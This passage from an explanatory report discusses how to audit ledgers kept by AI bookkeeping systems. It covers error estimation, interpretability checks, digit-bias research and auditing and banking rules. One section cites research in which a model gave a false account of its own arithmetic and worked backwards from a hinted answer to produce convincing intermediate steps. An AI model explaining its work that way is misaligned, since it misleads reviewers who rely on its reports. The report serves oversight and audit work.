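A company can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people check the same entries independently. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors and reviewer B finds 30, with 24 in common. Reviewer A found 24 of B's 30 errors, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all the errors, the total is

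40 / 0.8 = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together, they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about four remain. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a more exact formula for the average number missed:

(40 − 24 + 1) × (30 − 24 + 1) / 24 = 5.0

Their formula for the standard deviation gives 3.4, so the number could easily be two or eight. The company has to record which errors each reviewer found, not only how many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a method for factories that lack this information, but states that estimates should be more precise with it.

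The simple calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. The table shows three cases with 100 real errors, in which each reviewer finds 50 on average.

| Chance of finding an error | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every error | 25 | 100 |
| 90% for half the errors and 10% for the other half, the same for both reviewers | 41 | 61 |
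| 90% for one half and 10% for the other, with the reviewers' strengths reversed | 9 | 278 |

In the second row, both reviewers find mostly the same easy errors. This large overlap makes the search look thorough, so the estimate is much too low. Webster and Kemp advise treating the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find. Using two AI models as reviewers would probably cause the same problem, because their errors are correlated.

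The third row could arise if a person and a computer program check the same entries. In another study that Aurigemma and Panko describe, checking tools found a number stored as text 82% of the time, while people found it 15% of the time. The tools found a formula that covered the wrong range of cells 9% of the time, compared with 57% for people. When two checkers have such different strengths, they find few of the same errors, which makes the estimate too high.

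Errors that neither reviewer can recognize don't affect the counts. Suppose the company's manual wrongly describes forklift upgrades as repairs, and the AI system has misposted 30 of them. If both reviewers follow the manual, they will find 40 and 30 errors with 24 in common, so the estimate will still be 50, although the true number is 80. A third reviewer who uses the same manual would miss the upgrades too. An accountant from outside the company, who works from the accounting standards and the original job descriptions, would have a better chance of finding them.

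## What do checks on the model's internals add?

An internals check can expose a weakness in an AI system before it causes any errors in the ledger. It can also suggest why errors occur and where to look for more. It doesn't show how many entries are wrong or how much money is misstated, so the company still needs to check samples of entries.

### Five checks and the access they need

A design review examines how the vendor built the system. The reviewer checks which invoice fields reach the model, what its prompt contains, when the system sends an entry to a person, and whether a calculator does the sums. If the model never receives the description of the work, it can't tell a forklift repair from an upgrade, and the reviewer can see that without running the system. But the design shows only which information the model could use, and the model may not use all of it.

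Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an answer. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey such methods for finance. A popular one, SHAP, comes from game theory. It compares the model's answers with different combinations of inputs and averages the difference that each input makes. Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities that the forklift invoice is a repair:

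- 20% without the supplier's name or the description
- 85% with the name only
- 30% with the description only
- 91% with both

Adding the name raises the probability by 65 points without the description and by 61 with it, an average of 63. Adding the description raises it by 10 points without the name and by 6 with it, an average of 8. The two averages add up to the full 71-point difference between 20% and 91%, most of which comes from the name.

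A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the model's activations. A researcher could train one on invoices that people have labelled as repairs or upgrades. If the probe can then tell repairs from upgrades on new invoices, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when choosing an account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this limitation among the field's unsolved problems, because probes detect correlations rather than causes.

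Researchers can also trace a prediction through the model's layers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a final step turns the last layer's output into a probability for each possible next word. A technique called the logit lens applies that final step to earlier layers. It might show that "equipment" was the most probable word until layer 20, when "repairs" became more probable.

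Switching off parts of a model tests more directly what causes its answers. A researcher sets the activation of one or more neurons to zero, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. A related technique copies activations from one run into another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports using this technique on sums that a model got wrong. The researchers copied in the activations of about 50 selected neurons per layer from runs where the same sums were written as code or in words. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none, so the choice of neurons mattered.

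| Check | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Documents and settings | Which information the model receives |
| Feature attribution | A test copy that accepts altered inputs (some methods also need the weights) | Which inputs affect the answer |
| Probe | Activations | What information the activations contain |
| Tracing through layers | Weights and activations | Where in the model an answer takes shape |
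| Switching components off | A copy of the model that the researcher can modify | Which parts affect the answer |

The last three are harder to interpret than they appear in the table, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Tatsat and Shater emphasize sparse autoencoders most. These convert the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

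### Explanations and logs are different evidence

A language model will give reasons for an entry if asked, but those reasons are more output from the same model. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described the school method of carrying the 1. But tracing the computation showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

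In another test, the researchers gave the model a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce intermediate steps that led to that answer. The same could happen in a reconciliation, where the documents already contain the balance the ledger is supposed to match. A reviewer reading the model's explanation would see a plausible calculation that ended at the right total.

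A log of actions is more reliable, because ordinary software can record which files the system opened and what it posted. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a search system for financial questions that records which evidence it considered, what it rejected and why. In a test with 145 questions about company filings, none of the 426 items it selected concerned the wrong company, compared with 17% and 20% of the items selected by two keyword-based methods. Yet the system gave no more correct answers than a standard keyword search, and every method that used documents answered only 10% to 12% of the questions correctly. A model can therefore draw the wrong conclusion even when it receives the right documents and there is a complete record of where they came from.

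For the forklift invoice, a log would show that the system opened the repair firm's description of the work, but only a check on the model's internals could show whether the description affected the choice of account.

### "Benford's Curse"

*Benford's Curse*, by Jiandong Shao, Yao Lu and Jianfei Yang, traces one kind of numerical error from a model's answers back to its neurons. The researchers first found that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text closely followed Benford's law. They suspected that models trained on such text would tend to produce small digits even when the correct answer contained large ones.

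To test this, they assembled more than 1,000 problems for each of seven tasks:

- addition and subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a function
- finding a root to the nearest whole number
- solving a linear equation
- continuing a sequence of numbers

The correct answers contained every digit from 0 to 9 equally often, so a model that got everything right would write each digit 10% of the time. All six open models in the test wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were too rare.

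The imbalance was larger where the answers went wrong. For each wrong answer, Shao and colleagues recorded the first incorrect digit. The distribution of these digits was close to Benford's law. They could do this for only four of the models, because the other two process several digits at a time.

They then used the logit lens on problems where the model was uncertain. The digit 1 typically had little advantage in the middle layers and became the preferred digit in the last few. This late preference came mainly from the feed-forward parts, which contain the neurons, and much less from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The researchers also scored how strongly each neuron favoured each digit, and the combined scores had a correlation of 0.95 with digit frequencies in the training text. Any two lists that decline steadily from small digits to large ones will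 correlate strongly, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Finally, the researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. They tried this with four models on four of the tasks. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations, and for Mistral-7B on roots it fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. (An appendix to the paper gives −1.55 to +1.69 for the same experiment.)

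These small changes in accuracy are the net result of larger gains and losses. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Task | Share of 1s, before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 16.5% → 14.9% | 3.5% | +1.2 | 2.3% |
| Linear equations | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.1% | +0.7 | 4.4% |
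| Roots | 16.3% → 13.5% | 5.0% | −0.8 | 5.8% |
| Sequences | 14.1% → 12.4% | 4.7% | +1.3 | 3.4% |

Switching off any group of neurons would probably correct some answers and spoil others, so the corrected answers may not show, as Shao and colleagues believe, that the preference for small digits causes errors. Switching off the same number of random neurons would help to test this, but the paper reports no such comparison. The fall in the share of 1s is better evidence, though it shows only that the neurons they targeted promote the digit 1.

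The researchers don't claim that the training text caused the preference. To establish that, they would have to train models on text with different digit frequencies. They studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024, and say that larger models may behave differently.

### Newer evidence on digits and arithmetic

There seems to be no direct replication in larger or newer models. In the closest experiment, Huang and Liu (2026, *When Every Choice Is Correct*) asked models to pick a number from 1 to 40. Setting one late neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B, and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B. Setting a hundred random neurons to zero had almost no effect. However, they found no single neuron that met their criterion in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment also didn't test errors, because every number in the range was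 a valid reply.

Training text may not be the only source of such preferences. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model spread its choices less evenly. The tuned models usually favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, and their most common favourite from 1 to 100 was 42. Neither number fits a simple preference for small digits.

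Studies of arithmetic point to other causes of error. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, had models add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. Two kinds of mistake explained 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models either lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one had moved a few places sideways, or made carrying errors, where they carried a 1 when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

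*The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes carrying errors to internal noise, which does the most harm when a sum is close to the point where a digit carries. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found a different pattern in multiplication by small Qwen models, where a wrong digit among the last digits usually had the same parity as the correct one. A preference for small digits is therefore at most one of several causes of these errors.

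An accounting system can avoid much of this by leaving sums to a calculator, and a design review can check whether it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on long additions when it could run code, but it still made errors when it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly. Copying also caused some of the errors reported in *Benford's Curse*. One model turned 1026 into 1126 while restating an equation, a mistake that would overstate an invoice by $100 in a ledger. Another turned 14100 into 14110.

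### How such errors could weaken a digit test

A Benford test on accounts has nothing to find if the system's wrong digits follow the law too.

Suppose the invented company's amounts follow Benford's law, except that the system has replaced the first digit of 5,000 of the 100,000 amounts. If the replacement digits are evenly distributed from 1 to 9, the chi-square statistic will average about 109, far above the critical value of 15.5, and the test will almost always raise an alarm. If the replacement digits follow Benford's law, the statistic will average 8 and the test will raise an alarm only 5% of the time, the same as for correct books.

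A test of the first two digits may also miss copying errors such as $1,126 for $1,026, because 10 and 11 are both common first pairs.

Nobody appears to have shown this effect in real accounts. Shao and colleagues studied answers to mathematical problems, and the first wrong digit could be anywhere in the answer. In some accounts, a preference for small digits might even make errors easier to see. For example, if every genuine invoice is between $300 and $700, an amount that begins with 1 will stand out.

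### An internals check and a sample together

Suppose a feature attribution check suggests that the invented company's system chooses accounts mainly by supplier name. The system may then make mistakes when a supplier changes its name after a merger, because the new name has no history. The company's supplier list shows that 2,000 of the month's 100,000 entries are from renamed suppliers.

A general sample of 598 entries would contain about 12 from renamed suppliers. If 15% of the renamed suppliers' entries are wrong, there are 300 errors among them, or 0.3% of the ledger. The sample would miss all of these errors 17% of the time and would typically contain one or two. Even if the checker found that two of the 12 entries were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate among renamed suppliers would run from 2% to 48%.

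The company therefore draws a separate random sample of 300 from the 2,000 entries, which takes 50 hours to check. It finds 45 errors, or 15%. The interval is now 11% to 20%, or about 220 to 390 wrong entries.

The new names may not be the cause, since these suppliers might just send difficult invoices. To find out, the company runs a test copy of the system on the same 300 invoices with the old names restored. The correct accounts don't change, so the company can reuse its reference answers. If the system now gets only nine wrong, the new names explain 36 of the 45 errors, which is 12 percentage points of the error rate, or about 240 entries in the month. If the system uses a language-model agent, the company should also rerun the invoices with the new names, because some answers change from run to run anyway.

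The 15% error rate applies only to entries for renamed suppliers. If a random sample of 598 other entries contains no errors, the estimated error rate for the whole ledger is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.3%. Combining exact bounds for the two groups, as in the earlier example with low-confidence entries, gives an upper bound of about 1%. The company can't yet claim to be within its 0.5% limit, but it knows which 2,000 entries to correct first.

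If the targeted sample had contained hardly any errors, the company would have spent 50 hours learning that the system's reliance on names did little harm that month. It would still have reason to check again after the next merger.

### Can two analysts reach the same explanation?

Tatsat and Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, expect that examining a model's internal workings will become increasingly vital in finance. They value methods that intervene in a model over those that only observe it, because a bank could use them to suppress biased or non-compliant output as well as to explain it. Their experiments use GPT-2 and Gemma models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial text, but do not cover bookkeeping. They acknowledge that few firms use these methods yet.

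*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) casts doubt on one of the most developed methods, which is to find a circuit, a set of connections inside a model that supposedly explains a particular behaviour. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections in this analysis, on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

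An analyst looking for a circuit must choose, among other things, how to switch a connection off and how to score the result. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed program then described each circuit in a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the layers mainly responsible and the circuit's size.

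Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement. Two of these combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) to a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

Agreeing on some of the choices in advance helped only partly:

| What the analysts have in common | How often two statements differ |
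|---|---|
| Nothing fixed in advance | 73.2% |
| The same way of scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| The same circuit size, and statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

The circuits carried some information, since they were more consistent than random circuits, which gave different statements 38.2% of the time under the conditions in the last row. The study covers only one old, small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but has not yet run it. More than half of the surviving statements came from one of the four scoring methods, which affects the overall figure.

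Time is another obstacle. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, tracing 300 entries would take 900 hours, while checking them against their documents would take 50. An invoice with a contract attached would be far longer than those prompts.

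Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, also conclude that the field still has far to go and that current methods for dividing a model into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. This weakens the case for treating a circuit as proof of how an accounting system works, but it matters less if the company uses the finding to decide where to sample. In the supplier example, the attribution check predicted errors among renamed suppliers, and the company could test that prediction against documents even if another analyst would have described the model differently. If a finding leads to no such prediction, the company should at least ask whether it holds under other reasonable settings.

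### What remains possible without the weights

Many vendors offer access to a model without releasing its weights. A company that uses such a model can't switch off neurons or trace predictions through layers, and it can use probes only if the vendor supplies the activations. It can still review the design and the logs, and it can experiment with the inputs if the vendor provides a test copy that doesn't post to the ledger.

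The simplest experiment is to change one detail of an invoice and see whether the system assigns a different account. Suppose the company takes 200 old repair invoices and rewrites each description so that the work is clearly an upgrade. The account should change every time, but it changes for only 40. When the company keeps the description and replaces the supplier's name with an unfamiliar one, the account should stay the same, but it changes for 90. The system evidently relies too much on names, and the company has learned this without examining the model's weights. Tatsat and Shater note that such tests give limited insight into a model's internal structure, but the company doesn't need that insight to choose its next sample.

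Patterns in the errors can also point to a cause. Bie and colleagues had only the models' answers, but found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, so they concluded that the grouping probably contributed to the misaligned sums. A company could similarly sort its own wrong entries, for example by document layout or number of digits.

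A model's tendency to favor certain numbers may help the company detect an unannounced change of model. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several methods for identifying language models by how they tend to use numbers and symbols. One method is to ask a model repeatedly for a short answer, such as a number or a word, and compare how often each answer appears. If the vendor's product accepts free-form questions, the company could do this every week. A shift in the answers would be a reason to draw an extra sample of entries, though it wouldn't show whether accuracy had changed.

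Experiments on an openly available model are a poor substitute for access to the vendor's model. Huang and Liu's single-neuron effect appeared in two sizes of Qwen3 but not in a third, so a finding may not carry over even within one family of models. The company would have to test a finding from an open model on the vendor's system by changing inputs and checking entries against documents.

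## What do auditing and model-risk rules ask for?

Auditing standards require auditors to gather enough evidence about a company's accounts, whether people or software made the entries. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the international standards have separate rules for entries made by AI. US bank regulators have published newer documents on models and AI, but these are not binding.

| Text | Who it is for | Binding? |
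|---|---|---|
| PCAOB standards | Auditors of companies listed in the US | Yes |
| International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) | Auditors in countries that adopt them | Yes, once adopted |
| US guidance on model risk (April 2026) | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No |
| US framework on "super intelligence" (November 2026) | Examiners of national banks | No |

The first two bind auditors, not the companies they audit. Securities law requires companies listed in the US to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls, and it makes no exception for entries posted by software.

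### Testing a control and testing an entry

An internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors. Suppose the invented company requires a bookkeeper to review every invoice for which the classifier's top probability is below 95%. The classifier gave the $1,200 forklift invoice a 91% probability of being a repair, so a bookkeeper should have reviewed it.

To test the control, an auditor checks whether the bookkeeper received the invoice and reviewed it properly. To test the recorded amount, which auditors call a substantive test, the auditor compares the entry with the invoice and the description of the work. The two tests can give different results for the same entry:

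| What happened | Test of the control | Substantive test |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper reviewed a correct entry | Control worked | No misstatement |
| A correct entry skipped the review | Control failed | No misstatement |
| The bookkeeper approved the wrong account | Control failed, if the auditor repeats the review | $1,200 misstatement |
| An entry in the wrong account skipped the review | Control failed | $1,200 misstatement |

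The second row shows why correct entries don't prove that a control works. AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control, requires auditors to test a control directly, and they can't infer that it works from an absence of misstatements. Good controls don't prove that entries are correct either, and AS 2301 requires auditors to do some substantive testing of every significant account, however good its controls are.

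The auditor also sets a different kind of limit for a control, a tolerable rate of failures rather than a tolerable amount of money. By the same formula as for error rates, 59 random invoices without a lapse would support the claim that the review fails less than 5% of the time. If 5,000 invoices a month need review and 4% of them are wrong, a 5% failure rate would let about ten errors through. The test would provide no evidence about the other 95,000 entries, which never reach the bookkeeper.

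Under AS 2201, an auditor may rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed and the general controls over the computer systems still work. This is possible because software with fixed rules treats the same input the same way every time. A trained classifier might also qualify if the company can show that nobody has retrained it. Relying on an earlier test is hard to justify for a language-model agent, because its answers can vary from run to run.

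Many larger US-listed companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls as well as on their accounts. The UK relies more on the company's board. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* explains that, for financial years from January 2026, companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code have to declare whether their material controls were effective. The board decides which controls are material, and FRC guidance suggests considering those over external reporting and critical IT risks. The auditor checks the declaration for material inconsistencies with the accounts or the audit findings, but gives no opinion on whether the controls work. If a UK company's ledger depends on an AI system, its board therefore has to decide whether the review of doubtful invoices is a material control.

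### Samples

AS 2315 and its international counterpart, ISA 530, allow statistical samples and samples based on the auditor's judgment. Both require the auditor to give every item in the population a chance of selection and to project the misstatements found in the sample to the whole population. Neither sets a confidence level or a minimum sample size. The invented company chose the 95% confidence level and the resulting sample of 598 entries itself.

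ISA 530 allows an auditor, in extremely rare circumstances, to treat an error as an anomaly that does not represent the population, but only after extra work establishes this with a high degree of certainty. A bookkeeper's slip on one unusual day might qualify. An auditor would have difficulty showing that an AI system's error was unique when the same model processed every other invoice that month.

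### Expectations

An auditor can also predict an account's total and investigate large gaps, as in the example that predicted repair costs from the forklifts' running hours. AS 2305 and ISA 520 both require an expectation precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, reliable data behind it, and a decision about how large a gap is acceptable. (The PCAOB proposed a replacement for AS 2305 in 2024, so auditors should check which version applies to the year they are auditing.)

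If the gap is too large, the auditor has to obtain evidence for management's explanation. Suppose the company asks its AI system why repairs are $482,000 below the prediction, and the system replies that the forklifts needed less work. The auditor still has to check that explanation against invoices and maintenance records. Under AS 2305, a comparison with an expected total is unlikely to be enough evidence by itself for the most serious risks.

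### Tests of every transaction

Auditors increasingly use software to examine a whole ledger. The PCAOB calls this technology-assisted analysis and has amended AS 1105 and AS 2301 to address it. It says the amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for companies that use the calendar year.

Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that an auditor who doesn't properly investigate the items a test identifies may miss misstatements. For example, an auditor who compares all 100,000 entries with purchase orders and finds 700 mismatches can't count the other 99,300 as evidence and dismiss the 700 as noise. But Williams also saw a risk that doubts about what the old standards allowed would stop auditors from using such tests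 even where they worked better.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, noted in its approval order that the amendments also emphasize appropriate detail as part of what makes evidence relevant. Individual invoices can reveal offsetting errors that a monthly total for repairs would hide.

A new paragraph of AS 1105 covers documents that come from outside the company but reach the auditor through the company's systems, such as the emailed forklift invoice. The auditor has to understand where such a document came from and how the company received and processed it. The auditor then tests either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes.

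The paragraph doesn't mention AI, and the amendments mainly cover the auditor's own software. Records that the company's AI produces fall under the older, general requirement for information that a company supplies. Auditors have to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this.

### The international revisions are still drafts

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, has a similar requirement for information from the company. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, proposed new versions of ISA 500, ISA 520 and ISA 330, the standard on how auditors respond to risks (IAASB, 2026). The proposal does not include ISA 530, so the rules on sampling would stay much as they are.

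The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence that reflects digital records and more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure. Comments on the *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) are due by December 15, 2026, and the IAASB aims to have final standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). Auditors have to follow the existing standards until the final versions take effect.

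The IAASB also began a series of guides on AI in November. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) describes the first as non-authoritative, meaning it adds no requirements. The guide helps audit firms manage the quality of the AI tools they use themselves. It does not specify how many of a client's AI-posted entries an auditor should check.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave US banks more specific advice on checking models. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, recommended that banks review a model's design, monitor the model in use, and compare its output with what happened.

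SR 11-7 is no longer in force. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), dated April 17, the agency withdrew its version of the guidance and announced a joint replacement with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, lists errors in financial statements among the possible results of model risk, and it keeps the same three kinds of check:

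- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions. If its theory is hard to evaluate, they may use interpretability measures, a form of internals check, or compare it with other models.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's output with real-world outcomes.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, clients or data change.

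Outcomes analysis needs some adaptation for bookkeeping. A bank can check a model that predicts loan repayment because it eventually learns whether the borrowers repaid. A ledger entry has no such outcome, so the bank has to compare a random sample of entries with reference answers instead. The guidance also counts outlier analysis as outcomes analysis, although checking a ledger for outliers uses no reference answers.

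The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model-risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out that SR 11-7 had no size threshold.

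Its scope also depends on the kind of software a bank uses:

| How the bank chooses an account for an invoice | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules written by a person | No, because the guidance doesn't count them as a model |
| A trained classifier | Its principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
| A language-model agent | No, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI |

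If a bank replaced its classifier with a language-model agent, the guidance would therefore no longer cover its bookkeeping, even though the agent's answers are less consistent and harder to validate. The agencies excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls through their own risk management, and in April they planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI.

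### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary business systems. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and notes that it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (*The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

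The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents for staff. By this reasoning, a system that posts directly to the ledger would usually need stronger controls than one that drafts entries for a bookkeeper.

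Examiners may also treat an action outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank authorizes its agent to post invoices of up to $10,000, and the agent correctly posts one for $15,000. The control has failed, even though a substantive test would find no misstatement.

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognizes that validating a system once may not be enough if its output varies or if updates or new prompts change its behaviour. Checking regular samples of the output would address this, though the OCC's framework does not prescribe a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

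US regulators had already been asking banks whether they could track and audit their AI agents' decisions, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The questions centred on uses such as cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence of how examiners would assess AI bookkeeping.

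The invented company isn't a bank, so none of these banking texts applies to it, but it could still use parts of them. The April guidance recommends monitoring and outcomes analysis for vendors' models even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. It also covers cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. If the company's vendor changed the model during the month-end close, a bookkeeper could approve the larger entries until enough random checks were complete, which would be less disruptive than suspending the system.

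### Inspections and enforcement

No PCAOB inspection finding or enforcement case about a company's AI-produced records appears to be public yet, but the board may be preparing for such cases. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that on November 10 the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialized units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit.

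The PCAOB disciplines auditors, while the SEC can also bring cases against companies. A PCAOB case about the forklift repairs would depend on what the auditor did. If the AI system had recorded 420 repairs as equipment, an auditor who tested a proper sample and followed up on the errors in it might have met the standards, even if the sample missed the problem. An auditor who accepted the entries because of the system's good record, without checking any against documents, would be much harder to defend.
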